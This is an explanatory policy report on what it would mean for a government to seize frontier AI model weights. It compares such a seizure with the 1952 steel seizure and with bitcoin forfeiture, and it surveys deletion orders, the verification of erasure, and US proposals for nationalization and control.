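# Seizing AI Model Weights: What Custody Does and Does Not Accomplish

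## What model weights are and how seizing them differs from seizing a steel mill

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence model. The company that develops a model stores them as computer files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. Governments have taken an interest because the most capable models, called frontier models, now matter for hacking, intelligence work and military planning, and private companies control most of them. A government that wanted to take such a model away from a company might consider seizing the weights, much as American presidents have seized railroads and factories in wartime.

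Model weights are a file, so unlike a steel mill, they can be in two places at once. If a government copies a developer's weights, both have a working model. Most of the remaining work of taking custody follows from this, especially finding the other copies and limiting what the developer does with them.

### Weights, checkpoints and inference

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, which this report calls parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them in calculations. The program converts a user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds these with the weights to compute a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. It picks one fragment, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference.

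The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training, called fine-tuning, then changes how the model behaves, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests. An engineer who looks at one of the numbers cannot tell what it contributes.

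A training run can crash, or go wrong in ways that engineers notice only later, so they save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, writes that developers typically train a frontier model with many instances of the weights on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints along the way. The developer therefore starts copying the weights long before there is a finished model to seize.

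The size of a weights file is the number of parameters times the number of bytes that each parameter takes up. A developer that stores each number in 16 bits uses two bytes per parameter. Rounding the numbers to 8 bits halves the file, usually at some cost in accuracy. Take an invented developer, which will serve as a worked case, with a model of 2 trillion parameters at one byte each:

2,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 2 terabytes.

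At two bytes each, the same model would need 4 terabytes. Both figures are reasonable, since Barnett puts the weights of the top openly published models at around 1 terabyte. A portable drive can hold 2 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer that much in under half an hour. The hypothetical developer keeps 12 checkpoints and one backup of each, for a total of 24 files of 2 terabytes each, or 48 terabytes. It also has the model loaded on 500 servers at three cloud providers.

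A developer's customers do not receive the weights. A customer's text travels to a server, which runs inference and sends back the answer. A government agency could therefore be the heaviest user of a model without having a copy of its weights, and the developer could alter the service or cut it off from its end. Some developers do publish their weights for anyone to download. Seizing those weights has little point, because the government can download them like everybody else and has no realistic way to recall the other copies.

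### The steel seizure of 1952

The best-known American seizure of private industry happened during the Korean War, when the government was controlling wages and prices. The Truman Library's *steel strike 1952* recounts that the steelworkers' union wanted a raise, which the companies would not grant unless the government let them charge more for steel. Officials offered a smaller price increase than the companies wanted, and the union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. On the evening of 8 April, President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

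In practice, very little changed hands. According to the steel companies' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1952), Sawyer issued his own order the same day, announcing that he had taken possession, making the president of each seized company its "operating manager for the United States", and telling the presidents to run the plants under his supervision. Truman's order, which the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) reprints in full, let the existing managements carry on their functions unless Sawyer directed otherwise, including collecting and paying out money in the companies' own names. Sawyer was to return each plant once he judged that the national defense no longer required him to hold it and had reason to believe it would keep operating.

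Truman said in a broadcast at 10:30 that night that both "management and labor will then be working for the Government" and would have a clear duty to heat up their furnaces again (Truman Library, 1952). The union cancelled the strike call immediately.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a federal district judge ordered Sawyer to stop holding the mills. The appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, by five votes to four, so the government still held the mills when the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June.

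The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that Truman needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution to issue the order, and that he had neither. No statute authorized the seizure, and his position as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done. The president's power is at its maximum when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and at its "lowest ebb" when the act goes against Congress's will. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category.

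The steelworkers then walked out, and the strike lasted until late July. Its timing is fair evidence that possession had kept the mills running, as Truman wanted. For nearly eight weeks Sawyer controlled the mills' output because each plant had one set of furnaces, and whoever gave orders to the plant's manager decided what happened to all the steel it made. He had no reason to search for a second copy of the Youngstown works that the owners might be running elsewhere. The owners lost control the moment he gained it, without any further order.

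The companies sued over this loss. Their main fear, according to their petition, was that Sawyer would impose new terms of employment that would cost them several hundred million dollars a year and permanently weaken their bargaining position with the union. They could not have run the mills on their own terms while he held them.

### A mill, a bitcoin and a file of weights

A state can take some digital assets, such as bitcoin, away from their owners. An officer who searches a bitcoin suspect's computer finds a private key, a secret number that anyone can copy. Even so, the state can take the coins and leave the suspect with none.

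The coins are entries in a public ledger that records which coins belong to which address. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of it. To spend coins, the holder signs a transaction with the private key that matches the address, and the computers on the network reject any transaction whose signature does not fit. If the police copy a suspect's key, that achieves little by itself, because the suspect can still sign, as can a friend who has the key, and the coins go to whoever gets a transaction into the ledger first. So the police use the key to send the coins to an address whose key only the government holds. Once the ledger records the transfer, the suspect's old key can no longer spend those coins. The police do not need to find his other copies of the key, because those cannot spend the coins either.

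Weights resemble the key, but no ledger controls their use. A server runs a weights file without checking any outside record of who is entitled to use it, so the file works the same for a federal agent as for the developer. Nothing the government does with its own copy can disable the developer's copy.

In the worked case, agents with a court order could copy the 2-terabyte file that customers are using and leave within an hour. The government would then have a bare copy, meaning that it holds the weights but the developer keeps its own. The 24 stored files would be intact, and the 500 servers would keep answering customers, who would notice nothing. To get exclusive custody, in which only the government can use the weights, it would have to deal with all those files and servers, and with any copy it did not know about.

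If the government only copies a model's weights, the developer can still use the model but loses the secrecy of the weights. The steel companies complained, among much else, that possession would give the government access to their trade secrets. That was a side effect of losing control of the mills, whereas the loss of secrecy is nearly the whole effect of copying weights.

Agents could also remove the servers instead of copying the files. This would be closer to the 1952 steel seizure, because two parties can't run the same server on conflicting orders, just as they can't run the same furnace that way. But the agents would have exclusive control only of the machines, not of the weights stored on them. If they removed the servers from one of the three cloud providers, the developer could reload the model from a backup and keep running it at the other two.

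Something like bitcoin's ledger might be possible for weights if a developer kept them encrypted everywhere and only special chips could unlock them, after a key server approved. Whoever controlled the key server could then shut everyone else out. But Barnett gives reasons to doubt that this would hold against the developer. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct data from a chip's physical side effects, such as its power use, and a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to extract its own weights from secure hardware. The scheme also would not cover any unencrypted copy made before it began.

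A state that seizes something also wants to know whether the seizure worked. In April 1952, the government could check whether the mills were making steel. With bitcoin, anyone can check the ledger to see whether the coins have moved. But a government can't tell from examining its copy of a model's weights whether other copies exist. Barnett describes the verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem, but mostly discusses states trying to convince one another, and a rival state is harder to convince than a court.

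### Whether any government has done it

A brief search of the news up to December 2026 found no report of any government seizing a frontier model's weights by compulsion. This does not show that it has never happened, because a government could seize the weights in secret and forbid the company to disclose it. Copying weights does not interrupt service, so the model's users would see no outage.

The closest publicly known US case to a seizure of model weights is the Pentagon's February 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a Friday deadline to open its technology to unrestricted military use. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that officials threatened otherwise to end its contract, label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that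 lets the president direct private companies for the national defense. Anthropic was refusing to allow its technology to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

None of this amounted to a demand for the weights. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) suggests that Hegseth might be demanding Claude without the usage restrictions in Anthropic's contract, or might go further and demand that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safety limits. Either way, Anthropic would have kept the model and worked on the government's terms, which is closer to Sawyer's instructions to the steel presidents than to the seizure of a file.

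Anthropic refused. The government had threatened to commandeer the company, but the president instead told federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to BusinessToday's *Trump vs Anthropic*. The article also notes that the Act does not typically permit the government to seize companies. The government later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*.

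Since then Washington has focused on getting early access to models and influencing their release. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, found the United States "not close to formal nationalization". It described a new executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model before release, and a government-directed restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 that did not involve taking the weights. In its forecast, Beijing will steer its laboratories through procurement, model registration and the allocation of computing power, partly because a takeover could drive away the researchers who make a laboratory valuable.

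By October the American arrangements had become firmer, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described them as a de facto licensing system for AI models, built on a framework that the administration had not published. Such a system controls what companies may release but leaves the weights with them. At the end of November Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging Washington to treat the security of the frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision, which suggests that the government did not already hold the models.

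## What a seizure is meant to achieve, and how far a copy gets there

Officials who want to seize a model need to decide what the seizure is for, because copying the weights may achieve most of that purpose or almost none of it.

A government might seize a model's weights to use the model, to stop the developer from using it, or to keep it away from thieves and foreign states. It might also want to test the model for dangers, stop the development of more capable successors, or make sure the model stays available in a crisis. People who call for a government takeover of AI companies often have several of these aims in mind at once, though a step that serves one can set back another.

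### Aims that a copy mostly serves

A government that wants to use a model can usually pay for it. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic had brought Claude into classified government systems before its dispute with the Pentagon. Seizing a model to use it makes sense mainly when the developer refuses a particular use, as Anthropic did, or when an agency fears the developer will later change or withdraw the model.

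A bare copy gives such an agency much of what it wants. The agency can run the model without anyone's permission and fine-tune it for its own work. Developers' safeguards against misuse include refusals trained into the model and separate filters and monitors that run around it. The weights file contains only the refusals, so the model would still decline some requests unless the agency trained it not to.

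To use the seized weights, the agency would also need servers, software to run the model, and engineers. Some of what the developer's engineers know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully write it down, so taking their documents along with the weights might not be enough. To find out whether it has what it needs, the agency can put the same questions to its copy and to the developer's public service. If the copy gives worse answers, the agency is probably missing something. The copy will also lose value as developers release better models.

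For testing, a copy offers more than a customer account does. Testers who hold the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or supervision, and can fine-tune it to see what it can do once its refusals are gone. The developer can carry on as before. But the testers need to know that they have the same model as the public. If the developer hands over an older or tamer version, the tests could go perfectly without showing what the public model can do. The developer may also update the public model a week later, leaving the testers with an outdated copy. One sign that the testing had failed would be an attack that relied on an ability the testers had looked for and not found.

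A government that worries about a crisis, such as a war or the developer's bankruptcy, wants the model to keep working when the developer can't or won't run it. Nobody could retrain a frontier model in time, so the government must already have the weights. It also needs servers on standby, ideally air-gapped (physically separated from the internet and other outside networks), a crew that has run this model before, and a fresh copy after each update. An agency could test the arrangement with a drill in which it cuts itself off from the developer and its cloud providers for a week and tries to keep doing its job with the model.

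### Aims that a copy barely serves

Seizing a copy of the weights doesn't stop the developer from using the model. Preventing that requires a use restraint, which is a binding limit on what a developer may do with weights it still holds, or a deletion order, which is a binding instruction to destroy the copies. Anyone can see if the developer disobeys by continuing to serve customers, but without on-site inspections, outsiders probably won't know if its own staff quietly use the model to write code or design the next one.

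A government copy slightly increases the risk of theft, since thieves have one more place to break into. The government could help more by protecting the developer's existing copies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that without government assistance, it may be impossible to stop foreign states and other well-resourced attackers from stealing weights. Such assistance could include guards, background checks and warnings from intelligence agencies, none of which requires a seizure. If officials think that only the government can protect the model, they have to remove the developer's copies as well. Theft is hard to notice because the thief leaves the original file in place. The government might find out only when the model turns up on someone else's servers.

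A developer needs chips, data, code and staff to build a successor, and it still has all of them after agents copy the weights. A government that wants to prevent successors has to restrain training and monitor who uses large amounts of computing power. It also has to deal with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation can give a rival much of a model's capability without access to its weights.

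Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government might stop outside training runs indirectly, by using the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing hardware for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would stay in private hands. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people dispute whether the plan is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. It would fail if a comparable model came out of the developer's own labs, a firm founded by its former staff, or a foreign laboratory beyond the order's reach.

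| Aim | What a bare copy achieves | What the government must add | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | Most of the aim, since the agency can run and fine-tune it without permission | Servers, inference software, skilled staff | The copy won't run, or answers worse than the developer's service |
| Stop the developer from using it | Nothing | A use restraint or deletion order, and inspectors | The model still works for customers or for the developer's staff |
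| Keep it from thieves and foreign states | A slight loss, because there is one more copy to guard | Security for every copy, and a deletion order if the government wants to be the only holder | The model turns up on someone else's servers |
| Test it | Most of the aim, if the file matches the public model | Testers, the developer's software and documents, a fresh copy after each update | The file and the public model behave differently, or an attacker uses an ability that testers had ruled out |
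| Stop successors | Nothing | A use restraint that covers training, monitoring of computing power, limits on distillation | A comparable or better model appears |
| Keep it available in a crisis | The one part that nobody could rebuild in time | Standby servers, a practiced crew, an air-gapped site, regular updates | A drill without the developer fails |

### One developer and two agencies

In the worked case, with its 24 stored files and 500 running servers, an intelligence agency might want the model to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model for this in 2026, according to the Cairo Review.

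This agency needs one good file. It copies the version that customers are using onto its own servers and can ignore the other 23 files. If the transfer fails, it can try again, and it should know within days whether the copy works. The main drawback is that the developer is still selling the same model. If foreign network operators can buy it, they can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses first.

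Suppose another agency has concluded the model is too dangerous for anyone to use, perhaps because it gives good advice on making pathogens. If this agency copies the file, there are 25 stored files instead of 24, and the agency is further from its goal. To reach that goal, it has to destroy all 24, clear the 500 servers, and find any copies it hasn't heard of. Destroying 23 of the 24 achieves very little, since the developer needs only one.

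The difference between the two agencies' tasks is easy to put in numbers. Say that agents have a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying any given file, and that each file is a separate gamble. The chance that they get all 24 is

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79,

so at least one file survives about one time in five. With the same odds of copying each file, the intelligence agency would almost never come away empty-handed. Real gambles wouldn't be separate, of course. A developer that hands over an honest inventory makes all 24 files easy to find, and one that hides a single file has probably hidden more.

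Even if the agents got every file of the finished model, the developer could resume training from an earlier checkpoint, so the deletion order has to cover earlier checkpoints too. The developer could also start again from its data and code, or distill a new model from the old model's saved answers. The agency would need a ban on all three and proof of deletion, which nobody yet knows how to provide with certainty.

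The government would also have to consider that the developer might sue and win, as the steel companies did in 1952. The government could return a steel mill, but nobody could return weights after the last copy was gone. A judge might therefore require a court or other third party to keep a sealed copy that neither side may use. That would protect the developer's rights but leave one copy in existence.

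The two agencies could easily belong to the same government. If the intelligence agency reached the developer first, the other agency would have to take the model from its own colleagues as well.

### Who has proposed what, and why

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, includes the phrase "potential nationalization." It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to hand over weights, code and training data on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day.

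The bill would give the government a bare copy for testing, and a copy serves that aim well. Its ban on release covers only access outside the developer's custody, because that is how the bill defines deployment. A developer willing to pay the fines could keep using the model internally.

Nationalization is one of the options, later in the bill, that the department would develop "for preventing or managing the development of artificial superintelligence", which roughly means AI that can match or outdo people at most mental tasks and might escape human control. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal therefore link nationalization to stopping successors. The weights the department had collected for testing might help it judge how close superintelligence was, but they would not help it stop anyone. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*,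 the senators regard planning for extreme scenarios as a strength of the bill.

Senator Marsha Blackburn included a similar program in a much larger package, which her office presented in March as a discussion draft (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, covers the testing program and the ban on releasing a model before its developer complies, but does not mention nationalization. The draft itself does mention it, and the Cairo Review interprets the wording as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate policy plan.

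The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that handing weights to the Energy Department gives attackers another target. It cites 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014. That figure covers the whole department and is over a decade old, so it is weak evidence about a specially protected testing site. But the objection holds even for a very secure site, because the department's copy would not make the developer's copies any safer.

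Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that the country cannot leave it in the hands of a few oligarchs. Some readers took this October column as a call for a bailout, so in November he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

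Seizing only a copy would be useless for Ackerman's purpose, since the oligarchs would still have the weapon. Taking the companies makes more sense, because whoever runs a company can give orders about every copy it knows of, much as Sawyer could give orders to the steel companies' managers. The government would not control copies held elsewhere, though, and staff could resign. The plan also looks legally weak, both because of the Act's limits and because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

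Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two different measures. One is a bill, introduced in June 2026, for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The tax would give the public a large share of the profits, and possibly votes, but not the weights, so it serves none of the six aims directly.

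His September bill with Representative Greg Casar is aimed at successors. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Heffernan's hostile account, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and that companies in breach could forfeit their intellectual property and assets. So the government would take property only as a punishment. The regulator would also get complete access to the laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. That access would help it look for forbidden training runs.

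Adam Thierer opposes government ownership in any form in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He argues that competing companies discover which ideas work, whereas officials who part-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms and designs deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is strongest against proposals like Ackerman's and the tax on stock. It is weaker against copying a model for testing, since the developer would keep its model and go on competing, though it might invest less if it expected to have to share its work.

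The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also opposes nationalization and partial ownership. When an interviewer asked him in September whether the government should take stakes in the big AI companies, he replied "I hope not", as BOL News reported, and argued that the government should not get in the middle. His objection is to owning companies and helping to run them, and it does not rule out the kind of compulsion his own department threatened in February, when it wanted Claude on its own terms.

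### Control without custody

Others think the government won't need to seize AI companies, because it can get what it wants by adding one control at a time. The Cairo Review calls this soft nationalization, a phrase Thierer uses for equity stakes. The Review expects Washington to begin with visibility, through reports, tests and security requirements. Washington would then make permission conditional, for example by controlling some releases and who may use dangerous capabilities. After that, it might direct some of the companies' computing capacity and have them develop models in classified facilities. It would seriously consider taking a company over only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

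On this view, AI companies would come to resemble defense contractors, privately owned but closely tied to the state. The government would avoid a long fight over compensation and the Constitution. The Review also warns that the more freely Washington intervenes, the more attractive openly published models become, particularly Chinese ones.

Much of what Congress was considering in late 2026 fits this pattern. Senate negotiators from both parties wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, with a right of appeal to federal court, according to a Reuters report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). That article, which is partisan, also describes a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to slow, suspend or shut down AI products.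 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's framework, not yet a bill, which would require AI companies to obtain federal charters, as national banks do, and get approval before they release high-risk systems.

None of these proposals depends on the government holding weights. Their prospects were unclear at the beginning of December. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues could not yet tell what form the party's AI policy would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump still favored self-policing by the industry, and the accord he and the companies' leaders had signed in September was voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

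### Does the power to decide matter more than custody?

The Cairo Review concludes that the struggle is now over authority and no longer over ownership, and it treats custody as one of the things worth having authority over. In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take two models offline while the weights stayed where they were. This gives some support to a stronger claim, that it hardly matters who holds the weights if the government can decide on a model's release and use.

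The claim rests on four premises:

- The government wants the developer to do something, or stop doing something, and the developer is able to comply.
- The developer obeys.
- The government can tell whether the developer has obeyed.
- Nobody outside the order's reach has the weights.

If all four are true, the claim holds for stopping the developer's use and for stopping successor models. A government copy helps with neither, so the government can achieve them only through orders. The difficult part is checking whether the developer has obeyed. In June, any customer could see that the models were offline, but checking compliance with a ban on internal use or training would require inspectors.

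An order to keep a model running is no use in a crisis where the developer has gone bankrupt or an enemy has destroyed its data centers. The government would then need its own copy of the weights and somewhere to run it.

It also fails for thieves and foreign states, since a thief who has the weights can ignore any American decision about release. In these cases, who holds the weights and how well they guard them matters a great deal. This doesn't necessarily justify government custody, because the developer could guard the weights with government help.

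With enough authority, the government can make a developer open its service to testers, and that may suffice to test for many dangers. But if testers suspect that the developer is showing them a better-behaved version of the model than the one it uses itself, they will want the weights.

If the government's goal is to use the model, the value of a copy depends on whether the developer obeys. Anthropic's refusal in February left the government with less access to Claude than it had before the dispute. With a copy of the weights, and the servers and people to run it, the Pentagon could have carried on without Anthropic.

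## Finding every copy and ordering deletion

A government that wants to be a model's only holder, or wants nobody to hold it, has to get rid of the developer's copies. Agents can't destroy a file they don't know about, so they start by listing the places where the weights might be.

### Where the copies are

The earliest copies are the checkpoints and the working copies on the training chips. Engineers copy a checkpoint to test or fine-tune it, and any engineer may leave a file behind. Once the model is ready, the developer loads it onto the servers that handle customer requests. Backup software also makes scheduled copies of whatever is in storage.

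For the invented developer in the worked case, the list would look like this:

| Place | Copies in the worked case | Why a search might miss some |
|---|---|---|
| Stored checkpoints | 12 | An engineer may have saved an extra one for an experiment |
| Backups | 12 | Automatic systems may make more, sometimes in another country |
| Servers that answer customers | 500 | The developer rents more or fewer from day to day |
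| Training clusters | Not counted | Temporary disks can keep files from a finished run |
| Cloud providers' own systems | Not counted | A provider may duplicate stored files to guard against disk failure |
| Partners | Not counted | A partner may run the model on its own machines |
| Fine-tuned versions | Not counted | The numbers differ from the original's |
| Stolen copies | Unknown | The thief leaves the original in place |

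The checkpoints, backups and servers add up to at least 12 + 12 + 500 = 524 places. If the chance of missing a copy is the same at each place and independent of the others, it must be no more than about 1 in 52,000 for agents to be 99 percent sure of clearing them all. Servers are easier to clear than that figure suggests, because weights in a chip's memory disappear when the power goes off. But operators often keep a second copy on the server's own disk so that the server can restart quickly, and that copy survives a power loss.

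Investigators usually look for copies of a known file by its fingerprint, a short number computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight out of 2 trillion produces a different one. A fingerprint search therefore misses copies that have been fine-tuned, rounded to save space, or encrypted. Investigators can catch the fine-tuned and rounded copies by comparing the weights directly, since most will still be close to the original's. Direct comparison doesn't work on an encrypted copy, which looks like random data to anyone without the key.

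The list can also go out of date while the agents are working through it, because a developer that hears about them could send another copy to a different country. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second.

### What a deletion order has to cover

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models before, though much smaller ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has required it when companies trained models on data they had obtained or used unlawfully. A company that deleted only the data would keep most of what it wanted the data for. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data and trained advertising algorithms on it.

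Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled a similar case in 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about training face recognition on their pictures and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete any models "developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information within 90 days, then confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order bound the company, its officers, agents and employees, and anyone acting in concert with them who had actual notice of it.

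Everalbum also had to report on its compliance after a year, and again within ten days whenever the FTC asked. For ten years, it had to give its managers a copy of the order and collect signed acknowledgments. FTC staff could pose as customers and interview anyone connected with the company who agreed to talk. The order, which lasts 20 years, gave the FTC records, witnesses and the threat of prosecution, but didn't provide for technicians to examine the company's disks.

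For frontier weights, the 90 days would be a serious problem, because a single 10-gigabit link could carry 4,860 copies in that time. An order would have to start with a freeze that bans copying, moving and backing up the files from the moment the developer receives it. The three cloud providers should get the freeze no later than the developer does, so they can block transfers from their end. The freeze also has to protect the transfer logs, because a developer that deletes everything will also delete the evidence of what it copied.

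An order against the invented developer should expand the Everalbum wording to name checkpoints, backups, fine-tuned versions and rounded versions, so that nobody can argue that they are different models. It should also cover any model that the developer trained on the deleted model's outputs, and name the cloud providers and any partner with its own copy. As Wilf-Townsend notes, court orders typically do not bind people who were not part of the case, so an order to Meta to delete its openly published Llama model would not reach the copies that others have downloaded. The order should leave out the exception in the FTC's 2023 order against the camera maker Ring, which excused the company from deletion that was "technically infeasible," because a developer could use those words to keep any backup that was awkward to reach.

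The legal basis for ordering model deletion is weaker than one might expect from the number of FTC orders. As of 2025, Wilf-Townsend found no statute or regulation specific to model deletion and no court ruling on it. The companies settled, so the FTC never had to defend its authority. If challenged, it could cite its general power over unfair and deceptive practices and its right to ask courts for permanent injunctions. Copyright law offers another route, since a court may order the destruction of articles that can be used to make infringing copies. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models on that ground.

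All of this law concerns wrongdoing with data, so the government can't use it against a developer that trained its model lawfully, however dangerous the model is. The government would need other authority, and after the steel case it would be on much safer legal ground with an act of Congress.

Wilf-Townsend objects mainly that the FTC's orders can be wildly disproportionate. Under what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, a company must destroy a model if any of its training data was unlawful. Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009 percent of the text that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, and in principle one unlawful 500-word blog post could force a company to destroy a model that earns billions. He wants judges to ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how blameworthy the developer was, and whether a narrower order would solve the problem.

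If the government wants a model deleted because it is dangerous, the complaint about tiny amounts of data no longer applies, because the harm comes from the model as a whole. But it becomes more important to ask whether a narrower order would be enough. A judge who could prevent the harm by limiting how the developer uses the model would have little reason to order its deletion, particularly if many businesses rely on it. Wilf-Townsend argues that the judge should also consider those businesses' losses.

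The FTC's record gives little guidance on a model of that size. When the agency settled with Amazon in 2023 over children's recordings from the Alexa voice assistant, it let Amazon keep the models the company had already trained. The agency may also be growing less willing to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador describing data and algorithm deletion as "the more extreme measures," though he said all options were still on the table.

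### Proving that the copies are gone

An announcement that a developer has deleted its model could mean any of the following:

- A particular device no longer holds the weights.
- None of the copies that investigators know about survives.
- No copy exists anywhere.

In 2013, British officials got strong evidence that particular devices no longer held certain files, but it did them little good. The Guardian had secret documents about American and British surveillance from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, and the government insisted that the paper destroy or surrender them. On 20 July, in a basement of the paper's London offices, an editor and a computer expert destroyed the hard drives and memory chips with angle grinders. Technicians from the British intelligence agency GCHQ watched, took notes and photographed the work, according to The Irish Times' *Guardian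 reveals how it destroyed NSA, GCHQ files*.

The Intercept (2015) reports that the job took over three hours, and that GCHQ also had the editors destroy parts of keyboards, processors, trackpad controllers and power controllers. GCHQ may have included these components because they can contain small memory chips.

But the paper's editor, Alan Rusbridger, had already told officials that there were other copies abroad. DW's *Muzzling the press* reports that the copies in Brazil and the United States were still intact and that Rusbridger called the destruction a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism." The London devices were clearly useless afterward, but everyone involved must have known that other copies remained. Perhaps the government only wanted to leave foreign spies one fewer place to steal from, in which case the destruction helped a little.

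Inspectors can verify that weights have been erased from a device without physically destroying it. Ordinary deletion isn't enough, since it typically removes the file's entry from the disk's index and leaves the data there until something else overwrites it. Instead, the operator can overwrite the whole disk and let an inspector read it back. If the disk only ever held the weights in encrypted form, destroying every copy of the key also makes them unrecoverable.

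An inspector who distrusts the device's software can ask for a proof of secure erasure. She sends the device as much random data as it can store. She then asks for a checksum of all of it that depends on a number she reveals only at the end, so the device can't compute the answer early and discard the data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that answers correctly has no room left for the weights.

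Sending the data for a server with 30 terabytes of storage takes 6 hours and 40 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Doing this for all 500 servers one after another would take about 139 days, so the inspector would want many links. She also has to know each device's true capacity, including any spare space that the drive hides from its user, and cut the device off from the network. A connected device could send the weights to a neighbor before the test and fetch them back afterward.

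To show that none of the known copies survives, inspectors repeat these checks for every entry on the list, but the checks can't account for copies the list leaves out. Cloud providers' records can help find those. Providers track and bill for storage and transfers, and they have less reason to lie than the developer. If a provider's records show a 2-terabyte file that is missing from the developer's inventory, the list is incomplete and the developer's other claims deserve more scrutiny. But the records may not reveal a slow theft. An insider who sent out 100 gigabytes a day, hidden among other traffic, would have the whole file in 20 days.

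In practice, regulators have accepted much less. The dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014, and the FTC's 2026 settlement with OkCupid did not order any deletion. Clarifai then certified to the FTC that it had deleted 3 million photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models there had been or how long it had used them. The public therefore has no list against which to check the company's claims.

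Nobody can prove that no copy exists. Barnett argues that better record-keeping wouldn't fix this, because even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run could miss weights that the developer had extracted through a chip's physical side effects. A copy may also have been taken before the government started monitoring. He concludes that a state could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to convince other states that it had.

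Barnett would therefore watch for use of the model as well as for copies, by monitoring the chips that could run it. This is much harder than monitoring training, because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few chips. Inspectors would have to find and watch clusters that small. He thinks it would be far easier not to train such models.

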